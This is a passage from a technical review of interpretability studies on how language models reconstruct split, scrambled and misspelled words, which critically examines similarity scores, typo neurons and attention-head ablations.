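They applied the block from a chosen layer through the last and varied the starting layer. Accuracy dropped substantially when the block began in the early layers and much less when it began later, in all three models and on four datasets. In another run, they applied the block only in the first five layers, and the recovery score fell in every model and on every dataset.

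In one example, a model asked for the capital of France in single letters gave "Paris" a probability of 99.98%. With attention blocked only among the letters of "France", that fell to 18%, followed by Rome at 17%, Berlin at 12% and Madrid at 7%. The model still predicted cities, mostly capitals, but had lost most of the information about which country was meant. "Paris" may have stayed first because the block lets positions after the word attend to each of its letters, which could be enough to piece together part of it.

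A weakness of the layer-by-layer result is that starting the block earlier also blocks more layers, so some of the greater damage could come simply from blocking more. In a 28-layer model, a block starting at layer 1 covers 28 layers and one starting at layer 20 covers nine. Still, if blocking from layer 6 onwards does little harm and blocking from layer 1 onwards does a lot, the first five layers matter, at least when later layers can't make up for them. The run with only five blocked layers removes that condition for the recovery score, since it leaves the later layers unblocked. The cleanest way to compare depths would be to move a block of fixed width through the model and measure accuracy at each position.

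It is also possible that early attention is fragile in general, and that blocking the same number of links between different words would do as much harm.

### A test with a specificity control

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, dealt with both problems by changing one component in one layer at a time. They worked mainly with Llama2-7B and correctly spelled words that are normally a single token, and split each word into two pieces. They measured success by the cosine similarity between the hidden state at the last piece and the hidden state the unsplit word produces, taken two layers from the end.

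Cut words with higher similarity on this scale more often lead to the same prediction as the uncut word. In the fifth of words with the highest similarity, the most likely next token was the same 78% of the time, compared with 24% in the lowest fifth. Where the word is cut can greatly affect the prediction. After "ad" and "vanced", the model predicts words like "technology", as it does after "advanced". After "advance" and "d", it predicts "raft", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word.

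Busigin and Pinter then paired cut words that share their last piece. For example, "po" and "or" give a good representation of "poor", while "err" and "or" give a bad one of "error". They copied the output of one attention layer, at the position of "or", from the run with "poor" into the run with "error". If that output carries the information about the first piece, the second run should produce something like "poor". Before the change, the second run's representation had an average similarity of about 0.43 to the word from the first run over 6,409 such pairs, compared with 0.95 in the first run. Copying the attention output of the model's second layer closed 53% of that gap, more than the same change to any other single component in any layer.

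The control used ordinary pairs of words, such as "the cat" and "a cat", where there is nothing to assemble. On a measure suited to both conditions, the same change closed 50.8% of the gap for cut words and 6.2% for ordinary pairs. So early attention carries some information between any two neighbouring words, but its effect is about eight times as large when the pieces belong to one word. This is good evidence against the idea that interfering with early attention harms everything equally.

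Attention brings in the earlier piece of the word, and the feed-forward layer combines it with the last piece. In pairs that share their first piece, such as "folder" and "food" after "fo", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying the feed-forward output of the same layer closed 53%. Busigin and Pinter found that attention and feed-forward layers had the same roles in twelve models from eight families.

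They also disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about what the feed-forward layer does. When they scaled its output up from zero, the similarity rose smoothly from 0.78 to 0.95. They take this to rule out a lookup of stored words, but it is weak evidence against one.

 

A layer that looked up a stored vector and added it would also give a smooth curve, because scaling its output adds more or less of the same vector.

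When a word is split into more pieces, the middle ones help too. In words cut into five, spoiling the hidden states at the three middle positions lowered the final similarity by up to 21%, even though those pieces were the same in both words of a pair. Some information about the first piece evidently travels through the middle ones. This fits the damage Yang and colleagues saw when they blocked all attention within a word, since their words were split into even smaller pieces.

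### From single letters to misspellings

A misspelled word is harder to recover than a correctly spelled word split into single letters. The letters c-a-t spell one word exactly, but for "youneg" the model has to find a word that the letters do not spell. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (Jain, Day and Can, 2026) points out that a typo can also change the cues to a word or even its meaning.

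Losses in accuracy show how much this matters. Zheng and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues both tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and four of their benchmarks are the same. The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Every word cut into letters | Mistyped key in a tenth of words | Swapped letters in a tenth of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (questions about a passage) | 17.2 | 11.1 | 8.2 |
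| PIQA (everyday physics) | 18.4 | 17.2 | 12.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 23.4 | 12.0 | 13.9 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 16.0 | 18.0 | 27.8 |

The comparison is rough because the two teams used different prompts and started from different scores on clean text. The drop in scores from one wrong character in a tenth of the words is comparable to the drop from splitting up every word, and it is larger on the mathematics problems. Gemma-2-9B lost only 3.5 points on ARC-Easy when all its input was split into letters, but it lost between 5 and 22 points in Zhu and colleagues' tests with typos.

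Retokenized words can also cause more failures than typos, as they did when Jain and colleagues had OLMo-2-7B-Instruct write short programs from descriptions containing one or the other. OLMo-2 is the least robust to retokenization of the three models Zheng and colleagues tested, so the result may reflect the model more than the task.

There is reason to expect some of the mechanism to carry over. Zheng and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B pairs such as "farmer" split into single-letter tokens and "farme" tokenized normally, and asked which was misspelled. The base model chose correctly 48.2% of the time and the chat model 55.8%, where chance is 50%. The models seem largely unable to distinguish a correct word in single letters from a misspelled one, so they may well process the two in similar ways.

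Zhu and colleagues' own interventions used real misspellings. When they reduced attention to tokens with unusual hidden states, which are often fragments of misspelled words, accuracy on GSM8K fell further, by up to 31 points. They conclude that the model uses the fragments to rebuild part of the intended text. Their method weakens attention to a fragment from everywhere in the prompt, so it can't show whether the model needs attention between the pieces of a misspelled word, as it does between the letters of "France".

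They also gave Llama-3.1-8B the embeddings of the correct words while keeping the attention pattern from the misspelled text. This restored 56% of the lost accuracy, although the test used only a hundred problems, so the true figure could be anywhere from 24% to 88%. If the model had already fully recovered those words by itself, the correct embeddings would have made little difference. Accuracy got worse when the model kept the misspelled words but used the attention pattern from the clean text. Restoring both the embeddings and the attention pattern recovered 71% of the lost accuracy.

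## How close does a scrambled word come to the clean word?

Zhu and colleagues' experiment with correct embeddings suggests that Llama-3.1-8B recovers misspelled words only partly. In *Word Form Matters*, Wang and colleagues measured how far recovery goes by comparing the hidden state after a scrambled word with the one the clean word produces in the same place. They used the chat versions of Llama-3.2 with 1 and 3 billion parameters and Llama-3.3 with 70 billion.

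### The test words and the score

The text came from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia passages. Wang and colleagues chose words of at least ten letters that are single tokens when spelled correctly, which left 7,556 of 20,000 samples. In each word they shuffled a run of neighbouring letters and kept the first and last letters of the word in place. The scramble ratio gives the length of the run:

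SR = letters in the shuffled run / letters between the first and the last.

"Relationship" has ten letters between the "r" and the "p". Shuffling five of them, "onshi", gives "relatinioshp". The ratio is 0.5 because half of the inner letters are shuffled. The experiment used ratios of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. In a ten-letter word, a ratio of 0.25 only swaps two neighbouring letters, like an ordinary typing error.

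A second quantity, context integrity, describes how much of the surrounding text remains:

CI = context words kept / all context words.

Wang and colleagues replaced the other context words with underscores to keep the sentence the same length. At a context integrity of 0, the input contains only underscores and the scrambled word. Five levels of each quantity gave 25 conditions.

Their measure is the Semantic Reconstruction Score, or SemRecScore, which is a cosine similarity at each layer ℓ:

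SemRecScore(ℓ) = cos(clean(ℓ), scrambled(ℓ)),

where clean(ℓ) is the hidden state at the clean word's only token and scrambled(ℓ) is the hidden state at the scrambled word's last token. Both vectors come from the same layer. Unlike the logit lens, the score therefore doesn't require the layer to use the same format as the model's vocabulary tables.

### The scores by layer

At the input, the vectors for the scrambled and clean words are unrelated at every scramble ratio above 0, because the scrambled word's last fragment has its own embedding. The similarity score rises with depth, and it rises further for words with less scrambling. Wang and colleagues describe recovery by the last layer as near-perfect at a ratio of 0.25, while fully scrambled words reach only about 0.5. They also write that fully scrambled words lag by 30%, which is hard to reconcile with scores near 1 and 0.5. If the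 0.5 and the 30% are both right, words at a ratio of 0.25 reached between 0.7 and 0.8.

In the 1B and 3B models, the score rises until the last layer. In the 70B model, the score for heavily scrambled words levels off and then falls slightly in the last two layers. Wang and colleagues suggest that the larger model reinterprets these words as unrelated to the originals instead of forcing them to match.

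Similarity may also fall in the last layers because they prepare a prediction of the next word. A model may predict different text after a scrambled word even if it has identified the word. For example, it might expect more scrambled text, as some base models seem to. *TokDrift* (2025) found a similar late fall without any scrambling when it changed the naming and spacing in program code and compared hidden states before and after. In Qwen-32B, the similarity began near 0, rose and mostly settled in the middle layers, and dropped at the last layer. A late drop is therefore weak evidence that a model has lost the word's meaning. The similarity score also describes a single position, so it isn't directly comparable with measures that average the divergence over a whole prompt.

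### What would unrelated words score?

A score of 0.5 would mean halfway to the clean word if unrelated words scored 0. Their scores would be close to 0 if word vectors pointed in random directions. The cosine of two random vectors of length d is typically about 1/√d from zero, which is 0.016 when d is 4,096. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds that average similarities in transformers are far higher than this.

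This clustering of hidden states in a narrow cone is called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) was an early demonstration of it. In OpenAI's GPT-2, the hidden states of words drawn at random from text had an average similarity of about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and almost 1 in the last layer.

A few of the numbers in each vector can be enough to give unrelated vectors a high cosine similarity. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term for each number, so a number that is very large in every hidden state dominates the total. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, although they share only the 10. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) finds such "rogue dimensions" in transformer language models and shows that they dominate the similarity of any two tokens.

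Newer models vary widely in how similar their hidden states are to one another. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, report an average similarity of 0.99 between random hidden states in Qwen3-8B. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reports a similarity between the last hidden states of different prompts of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, but 0.8 in a Pythia model. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, report 0.87 for pairs of unrelated questions in the 70B model that Wang and colleagues used.

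| Model | What the similarity compares | Average | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Mistral | Last hidden states of different prompts | about 0.2 | *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation* |
| Llama2-7B | Different words with the same last piece | 0.43 | Busigin and Pinter |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Averages over unrelated questions | 0.87 | Park and colleagues |
| Qwen3-8B | Random hidden states | 0.99 | Holmström and colleagues |

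None of these figures is the right baseline for scrambled words. The 0.87 comes from the right model, but Park and colleagues first averaged the hidden states of all the tokens in a question. Averaging cancels much of what distinguishes one token from another and leaves the shared direction, so single words should score lower. Another estimate in the same paper implies 0.98 for this model, which shows how much the result depends on how it is calculated. Busigin and Pinter's figure is more comparable because it compares single words at their last positions, but it comes from an older model and correctly spelled words.

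To correct for a baseline μ, Park and colleagues use

corrected similarity = (s − μ) / (1 − μ),

which is 0 for a pair no closer than unrelated inputs and 1 for an identical pair. With a baseline of 0.2, a score of 0.5 becomes 0.38. With a baseline of 0.43, it becomes 0.12, and the fully scrambled words would hardly be closer to their clean forms than to other words. Lightly scrambled words do much better in either case. A score of 0.8 becomes 0.75 or 0.65.

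The similarity between the clean and the scrambled word could rise with depth partly without any recovery, so the rise also needs a baseline. *OrthoRank* (2025) finds that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, the hidden states of other tokens gradually turn towards that of the "sink" token, usually the first in the text, which attracts a lot of attention whatever it means. If the hidden states of the clean and the scrambled word both turn towards the same vector, they become more similar to each other. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) finds that in two older Llama models, the similarity of randomly chosen words jumps in the second layer, then falls, stays fairly level through the middle layers and rises again towards the end.

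Wang and colleagues report no baseline of this kind. A suitable one would compare the original clean word, at every layer, with a different scrambled word in the same place in the same sentence. Without it, the height of their curves is hard to interpret. The gaps between the curves are more informative, because words at ratios of 0.25 and 1 are measured in the same sentences and at the same layer of the same model, so anisotropy alone can't explain why one group scores so much higher.

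Fragmentation might explain part of the gap, since a lightly scrambled word can keep longer familiar pieces. Testing this would require splitting the clean words into as many tokens as the scrambled ones, a control that Tsuji and colleagues used for typos.

Another way to handle rogue dimensions is to use a measure that is less sensitive to them. In *Semantics or Spelling?*, Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel replaced one random letter in each of about 68,000 words and compared the hidden states of the original and altered words. They used cosine similarity and also Spearman correlation, which compares the rank order of the numbers in two vectors, so one huge number counts no more than any other. They found that changing a single letter can reduce the similarity by 60%, and that words made of fewer tokens are more sensitive. Wang and colleagues' test words are all single tokens, so by this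 result they belong to the most sensitive group.

### Does the score track the model's predictions?

Wang and colleagues checked their score against the model's output. For each scrambled word, they measured how far the model's probabilities for the continuation differed from those after the clean word. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is 0 for identical probabilities and grows as they diverge. For two scramble ratios i and j of the same word, they then computed

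C = (score at i − score at j) × (KL at i − KL at j),

with the scores taken from the last layer. C is negative if the version with the lower similarity also has the larger divergence, as it should. The share of negative results rose sharply even for small differences between the two ratios, and it approached 100% as the difference approached 1.

The method guarantees part of this result. Two ratios can differ by 1 only if one is 1 and the other is 0, and a ratio of 0 means comparing the clean word with itself, which gives a similarity of 1 and a divergence of 0. Any scrambled version will have a lower similarity and a higher divergence, so C must be negative. The clean word is also in one of the four possible pairs of ratios that differ by 0.25, one of the three that differ by 0.5 and one of the two that differ by 0.75. If every other pair had an even chance of being negative, the share of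 negative results would still rise from 63% to 67%, 75% and 100% as the difference grew from 0.25 to 1.

More scrambling lowers the similarity and raises the divergence, so the two would be correlated even if similarity carried no other information about a particular word. A stricter test would hold the scramble ratio fixed and check whether words with higher similarity have smaller divergences. Busigin and Pinter found a link between higher similarity and unchanged predictions, which comes close to this test, but only for correctly spelled words.

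Wang and colleagues' check is reasonable support for using similarity between hidden states near the end of a model, where it should reflect what the model is about to predict. It is less clear that similarity there identifies the word. Two different words that usually precede "of" may have similar last hidden states because the model makes the same prediction after both. The check doesn't cover the middle layers, where a word's identity should be easier to separate from the prediction.

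### Attention to the pieces of the word

Wang and colleagues also measured how much attention the last token of a scrambled word pays to the word's own tokens. Their measure, AttentionSelf, adds up these weights over all attention heads in a layer:

AttentionSelf = sum over heads h and tokens t in the word of A_h(last token, t).

The summed attention to a word's own tokens increases with the scramble ratio at every layer of all three models. Wang and colleagues conclude that harder words require more processing of their form. But heavier scrambling may also split a word into more tokens, which adds terms to the sum. For a clean word, which has only one token, the sum is just that token's attention to itself. Comparing scrambled words with clean words split into the same number of tokens would show how much of the increase is due to the scrambled letters.

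In the 70B model, the measure of attention to a word's pieces stays low through most of the second half of the layers, then rises steeply in the top layers. The similarity score doesn't rise with it, and falls slightly in the last two layers. So more attention to a word's pieces doesn't necessarily bring its hidden state closer to the clean word's.

This attention is concentrated in a few heads, which Wang and colleagues call form-sensitive. In the 1B model, heads 14, 24 and 25 of the last layer attend strongly to the word at every scramble ratio, while heads 2 and 3 of the lowest layer do so only when the word is scrambled. Heads 12 and 26 in the middle layers seem to cause most of the rises and falls in attention between layers. More heads become active as scrambling increases, but the main ones stay the same. The larger models also have form-sensitive heads.

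The three heads in the last layer are poor candidates for a repair mechanism. They are just as active for clean words, where the measure can detect only a token's attention to itself, so they may favour the current position for any word. The two heads in the lowest layer are better candidates, since other experiments found that models combine the pieces of correctly spelled words in the first few layers. But they could be general-purpose heads that attend to the preceding token, which the measure doesn't count for a clean single-token word because it lies outside the word. Wang and colleagues did not switch any of these heads off, so their results show where the attention goes but not whether recovery depends on it.

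### Why context made so little difference

Removing the context hardly changed the similarity scores. At a scramble ratio of 0.25, the scores were nearly the same at every level of context, dropping slightly only when none remained. In the 3B model, even fully scrambled words scored about the same with no context as with all of it. Wang and colleagues conclude that models reconstruct words mainly from their form. Consistent with this, Kaplan and colleagues found that retrieval of misspelled words was only slightly lower without the preceding text.

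The experiment tests only part of the context, because a decoder such as Llama cannot use the words to the right of the scrambled word. In the passage with "relatinioshp", the next words, "with the dictator", would be a useful clue, but replacing them with underscores cannot affect the score.

Feng and colleagues showed this limit with five-word sentences. They trained probes to predict a property of one word, such as whether the subject is animate, from the hidden state of another word. With a small Llama model, the probes did badly when they read a word that came before the target. With BERT, an older model in which every position can attend to words on both sides, they did well from any position.

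*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) gives context a much larger role. Sperduti and Moreo asked why a model could read text at all if it ignored the order of letters inside words. Such a model couldn't tell "form" from "from", which differ only in the order of their inner letters. To count these collisions, they sorted the inner letters of every word in the British National Corpus alphabetically and looked for words that became identical. They repeated the count with all the letters sorted, which also merges pairs like "listen" and "silent".

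| | Inner letters sorted | All letters sorted |
|---|---|---|
| Words that collide with another | 1,372 | 13,904 |
| Share of the vocabulary | 0.12% | 1.27% |
| Average occurrences of each | 1,828 | 2,567 |
| BERT's accuracy in choosing the right word | 96.58% | 97.01% |

Colliding words make up a larger share of running text than of the vocabulary. The vocabulary has about 1.1 million entries because it includes every distinct string between spaces, and many of these are rare. Multiplying the number of colliding words by their average frequency gives about 2.5 million occurrences with inner letters sorted and 36 million with all letters sorted. The corpus has roughly 100 million words, so colliding words make up about a third of running text when all letters are sorted. They include common words such as "with", which collides with "whit", and "how", which collides with "who".

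For the last row of the table, Sperduti and Moreo hid each colliding word in its original sentence and had BERT score a short list of candidates. BERT saw the correctly spelled words on both sides of the gap, but not the scrambled form. It was right about "form" 99.7% of the time, even though "from" is much more common, so it evidently used the sentence. It did worse on rare words with similar uses, and was right about "spectre", which collides with "sceptre", only 39.1% of the time.

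The two findings are compatible because context can be sufficient for a task and still add little if the letters already identify the word. Sperduti and Moreo show that context contains enough information to choose between a few candidates, and Wang and colleagues show that removing context barely changes how close a decoder's hidden state comes to the clean word.

The choice of words makes this likely, because Wang and colleagues used words of at least ten letters, which have few or no competing readings. Among Sperduti and Moreo's examples, the longest pair that scrambling can confuse, "rewarding" and "redrawing", has nine letters. A scrambled "relationship" has only one plausible reading, whereas "tehre" could be "there" or "three". A fairer test of context would use words like "tehre" and vary only the text to their left. There is some reason to expect an effect, since the typo neurons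 that Tsuji and colleagues found appear to use wider context.

### Training a model on scrambled text

Sperduti and Moreo also trained three small BERT models from scratch on English Wikipedia. One read clean text, one read text with the inner letters of each word sorted, and one read text with all letters sorted. Words of fewer than four letters stayed as they were, and each model had its own tokenizer. The scores below are averages over eight tasks from GLUE, a set of tests of English comprehension:

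| Training text | 500,000 steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.712 | – |
| Inner letters sorted | 0.675 | 0.709 |
| All letters sorted | 0.694 | 0.694 |

With four times as much training, the model that read words with sorted inner letters almost matched the clean model, while the model that read fully sorted words did not improve. The first comparison favors the sorted text because the clean model had no extra training. Sperduti and Moreo infer that sorting the inner letters hides information in a way that a model can learn to work around, whereas sorting all the letters destroys some of it. Both kinds of sorting did the most harm on a task about grammatical acceptability. After equal training, the clean model scored 0.195 on that task, the model with sorted inner letters scored 0.106, and the model with fully sorted words scored 0.072.

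These models could learn the scrambled words as new vocabulary, without recovering the clean words. Sorting always turns "people" into "pelope", which became a single token in the model's vocabulary, so the model could learn its meaning from the words around it, as it would for any other word. Someone who scrambles a word by hand may produce a different string each time, and a model trained on ordinary text has to relate each string to a word it knows. Sperduti and Moreo make a similar point and do not present the result as parallel to human tolerance for scrambled letters.

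### The comparison with human readers

Wang and colleagues contrast their models with people, who they write depend more on context when a word's form is not enough. They did not test any readers themselves. Rayner, White and colleagues (2006), in *Raeding wrods with jubmled lettres*, tracked the eye movements of 30 students reading 80 sentences, with letters swapped in about 40% of the words. Reading speed depended on where the swap was:

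| Position of the swap | Example | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|
| None | problem | 255 |
| Inside the word | probelm | 227 |
| At the end | problme | 189 |
| At the beginning | rpoblem | 163 |

The students answered questions about the sentences accurately, although half of them said they hadn't understood a few of the words. Scrambled letters mainly slow people down, making their eyes pause more often and for longer. A model runs every token through the same number of layers and can't give a difficult one extra processing, so scrambling degrades its hidden states and its answers instead.

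Word form matters a great deal to people too. Rayner and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which reading took three times as long when dissimilar letters replaced the inner letters of words, as in "prkylem", and four times as long when they replaced the letters at the beginning, as in "fyoblem". They conclude that readers cannot rely on context alone. People and language models therefore differ less in this respect than Wang and colleagues suggest.

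Wang and colleagues tested only swaps inside a word, the kind human readers cope with best. Matthews and colleagues found a loss of up to 60% from replacing a letter. Scores from words that keep all their letters, with the first and last in place, may therefore be too favourable to represent misspellings in general.

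## Are there neurons and attention heads that repair typos?

If a language model has parts that specialize in repairing misspellings, removing them should make it worse at handling typos and change little else. Tsuji and colleagues looked for such parts in ten open-weight models: Gemma 2 (2, 9 and 27 billion parameters), Llama 3 (1, 3 and 8 billion) and Qwen 2.5 (3, 7, 14 and 32 billion).

### Naming a word from a misspelled definition

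The models had to name a word from its definition in WordNet, a lexical database of English. For "a young swan", the answer is "cygnet". Tsuji and colleagues started with 62,643 word-definition pairs and kept, for each model, the 5,000 it answered correctly with the most confidence (1,000 for the Llama models). Every model's accuracy on the definitions without typos is therefore 1.00.

They then inserted a random letter or digit into the words of each definition that most influenced the model's prediction of the answer. This could turn "a young swan" into "a youneg s5wan". With a single typo, accuracy ranged from 0.69 for Llama-3.2-1B to 0.96 for Qwen2.5-32B.

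Some of the wrong answers suggest that the model had recovered the misspelled word. For "a thin porzridge", Gemma-2-9B answered "porridge" instead of "gruel". In other cases the typo carried over into the answer, as when the model answered "Sringi" instead of "Sindhi" for a native of "Srind". A correct answer doesn't prove recovery either, since a model can sometimes ignore the misspelled word and rely on the rest of the definition. Tsuji and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to later research to separate recovery from reliance on context.

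### Why the experiment needs split words

A neuron that responds to "you / neg" but not to "young" might be reacting to the misspelling, or it might help combine the pieces of any split word. The control "y / oung", which is split but spelled correctly, distinguishes these possibilities. A neuron counts as specific to typos only if it responds more strongly to the misspelled word than to either correctly spelled version.

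The control doesn't fully match the tokens. A digit in the middle of a word is unusual in a way that "oung" is not, so a neuron that only responds to digits inside words could pass the test without repairing anything.

### Typo neurons

A neuron here is one of the numbers that a feed-forward layer computes between its two main steps, and its activation is the value of that number. Tsuji and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the tokens of the altered word and the position just before the answer, then over all definitions. The score of neuron n is

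Δ(n) = s_typo(n) − max(s_clean(n), s_split(n)),

where s is the average activation on each version of the text. Three invented neurons show how it works:

| Neuron | Clean | Split | Typo | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.9 |

Neuron A gets a low score because it responds to any split word. Without the control, A and B would both score 0.8. Neuron C's activation drops when the input contains a typo. The method misses neurons like C, although a drop in activation could also help repair a typo.

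Tsuji and colleagues called the 0.5% of neurons with the highest scores "typo neurons." Gemma 2 has many of them in the first fifth of its layers, while Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 have many in the last fifth. All the models also have many in the layers in between.

Tsuji and colleagues interpreted these locations using earlier accounts of what layers do at different depths. In those accounts, early layers combine tokens into words, and late layers turn words back into tokens for output. Both steps depend mainly on local context, meaning the other tokens in the same word. Middle layers bring in the rest of the text. Tsuji and colleagues infer that Gemma 2 repairs typos early, that Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 do so late, and that the middle layers of all the models do the core of the repair that depends on wider context.

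They measured where the neurons are but relied on other studies for what the neurons do. The average includes the position just before the answer, so some late neurons may instead be responding to the model's uncertainty about its answer, which a typo may increase.

Some of the early typo neurons that distinguish Gemma 2 from the other families may be signs of failure rather than repair. Tsuji and colleagues compared 100 definitions that each Gemma 2 model answered correctly despite a typo with 100 that it got wrong. In all three sizes, correct answers were associated with more typo neurons between 20% and 40% of the model's depth. In the 9B and 27B models, wrong answers were associated with more typo neurons in the early layers. They state that their method cannot distinguish neurons that repair typos from neurons that typos disrupt.

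### Removing the typo neurons

For the ablation, Tsuji and colleagues identified typo neurons from 100 definitions, set their outputs to zero and tested the model on the remaining definitions. For comparison, they did the same with an equal number of random neurons. Each definition in the typo test had one typo:

| Model | Typos: all neurons | Typos: no random neurons | Typos: no typo neurons | Clean: no random neurons | Clean: no typo neurons |
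|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
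| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

Without its typo neurons, Gemma-2-2B scored 0.73 instead of 0.86 on definitions with typos, and 0.84 instead of 1.00 on clean ones. The neurons are therefore important but not specific to typos. Tsuji and colleagues conclude that these neurons may also process general features of grammar and word structure, and suggest that training a model to understand context better could make it more robust to typos.

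General damage to the model could explain roughly all of the loss. If removing the neurons made Gemma-2-2B worse at naming words but left its handling of typos intact, it should still answer about 84% of the items it previously got right despite a typo. Those items were 86% of the total, so the expected accuracy is 0.84 × 0.86 = 0.72, and the actual figure was 0.73. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the two causes of error are independent.

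By this estimate, six of the ten models did no worse on typos than general damage would predict. The other four, Llama-3.2-1B and the Qwen 2.5 models with 3, 14 and 32 billion parameters, scored 4 to 6 points lower than predicted. Some of Qwen 2.5's typo neurons may therefore do something specific to misspellings. Tsuji and colleagues ran each experiment only once and used only inserted characters, so the experiments need repeating, ideally with other kinds of typo.

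Random neurons may also be too lenient a comparison. Typo neurons tend to be strongly active, at least on misspelled text, and switching off active neurons probably does more harm than switching off less active ones. A stricter control would be to switch off equally active neurons with scores near zero.

### Typo heads

To find attention heads that respond to typos, Tsuji and colleagues measured how concentrated each head's attention is. For a position that can attend to m tokens, they calculated

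concentration = KL(attention, uniform) / log₂ m,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and "uniform" means equal attention to every token. The result is 0 if the head spreads its attention evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one token. With four tokens and all the attention divided equally between two of them, it is 0.5.

They combined these values over all positions in the prompt and applied the same subtraction as before:

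Δ(h) = s_typo(h) − max(s_clean(h), s_split(h)).

Tsuji and colleagues classed the 1.5% of heads with the largest scores, positive or negative, as typo heads. In every model, the most negative score was about ten times as large in magnitude as the most positive one. They infer that heads deal with typos by attending widely to the context rather than focusing on particular tokens.

The formula doesn't support that inference well. Suppose a head scores 0.6 on clean text, 0.4 on split words and 0.5 on typos. Its Δ is −0.1, even though it is more focused on typos than on split words. Subtracting the larger of two values also tends to push scores below zero when typos make no difference. This makes the neuron test stricter, since only high positive scores count there, but it can wrongly identify heads as attending widely.

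The ablation results for heads are much less consistent than those for neurons:

| Model | Clean: no random heads | Clean: no typo heads | Typos: no random heads | Typos: no typo heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.37 |

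In Gemma-2-2B, the typo heads mattered more than the random ones, but in the two larger Gemma models they mattered less. In an earlier preprint, Tsuji and colleagues took this to mean that typo heads matter little in larger models. In the published paper, they interpret the same numbers as evidence that many heads cooperate to repair typos. These results don't show which interpretation is right, because removing 22 random heads lowered Gemma-2-27B's score on clean text by 65 points, and that selection may have included heads the model needs for almost everything.

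In all three Llama models and the two largest Qwen models, removing either set of heads cut accuracy to 0.18 or less. When Llama-3.2-3B lost 10 random heads out of 672, it answered one question with "bridge" followed by a long string of "and". We can't learn much about typos from a model in that state. Tsuji and colleagues say that their head ablation did not always work outside Gemma 2, and they don't know why. Replacing a head's output with its average value, instead of zero, might do less unintended damage.

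The typo heads matter most clearly in Qwen2.5-3B, but general damage is enough to explain the accuracy the model lost on typos when they were removed. Without these heads, it scored 0.46 on clean text and 0.41 on typos. Multiplying 0.46 by 0.92 gives 0.42, almost exactly the typo score.

Tsuji and colleagues also looked at what some typo heads in Gemma-2-9B attend to when "processed" is misspelled as "pbrocessed" in the definition "not refined or processed". One head in layer 5 links words with related meanings, which could help the model infer the misspelled word from "refined". Another, in layer 30, attends to words that are split in unusual ways, whether or not they are spelled correctly. A third, in layer 2, picks out sentence boundaries, and typos may simply disrupt it.

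### A word-merging head in Llama-3.2-1B

*Tracing Typos in LLMs*, a course project published on the forum LessWrong, examined how Llama-3.2-1B corrects a single word with almost no context. The project found an attention head in the first layer that moves information between tokens of the same word. When asked for the meaning of "comptuer", the model described a computer. When this head's output was set to zero, the model answered that the word is a verb meaning "to be a part of something".

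For a more systematic test, the author gave the model prompts of the form "incorrect: [misspelled word], correct:". All the misspellings swapped the first two letters, and the author kept only words that the intact model corrected. The measure was the logit difference,

logit(correct word) − logit(first token of the misspelling),

where a logit is the model's raw score for a possible next token. A smaller difference means that the model is more inclined to repeat the misspelling. The author removed every attention head in turn, and only the merging head had a large effect. The runner-up was an induction head, a kind of head that continues patterns from earlier in the text, and the repetitive prompts probably account for its role. Removing early feed-forward layers also hurt correction, but it damaged the model's performance on everything else as well.

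Removing the merging head had no noticeable effect on text without typos, but this may be because common words are usually single tokens, which give the head nothing to merge. The result therefore doesn't establish the specificity to typos that Tsuji and colleagues failed to find. The author doesn't describe the head as exclusive to typos and expects it to handle rare words too. Testing it on correctly spelled words split into several tokens would show whether misspelling affects what the head does.

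The author then applied the logit lens to the head's output. The top results were usually words that began with the last letter of the preceding token, though the author had expected the token itself. For "ewather", a misspelling of "weather" that the tokenizer splits into "ew" and "ather", they included "weld", "ward" and "wallet".

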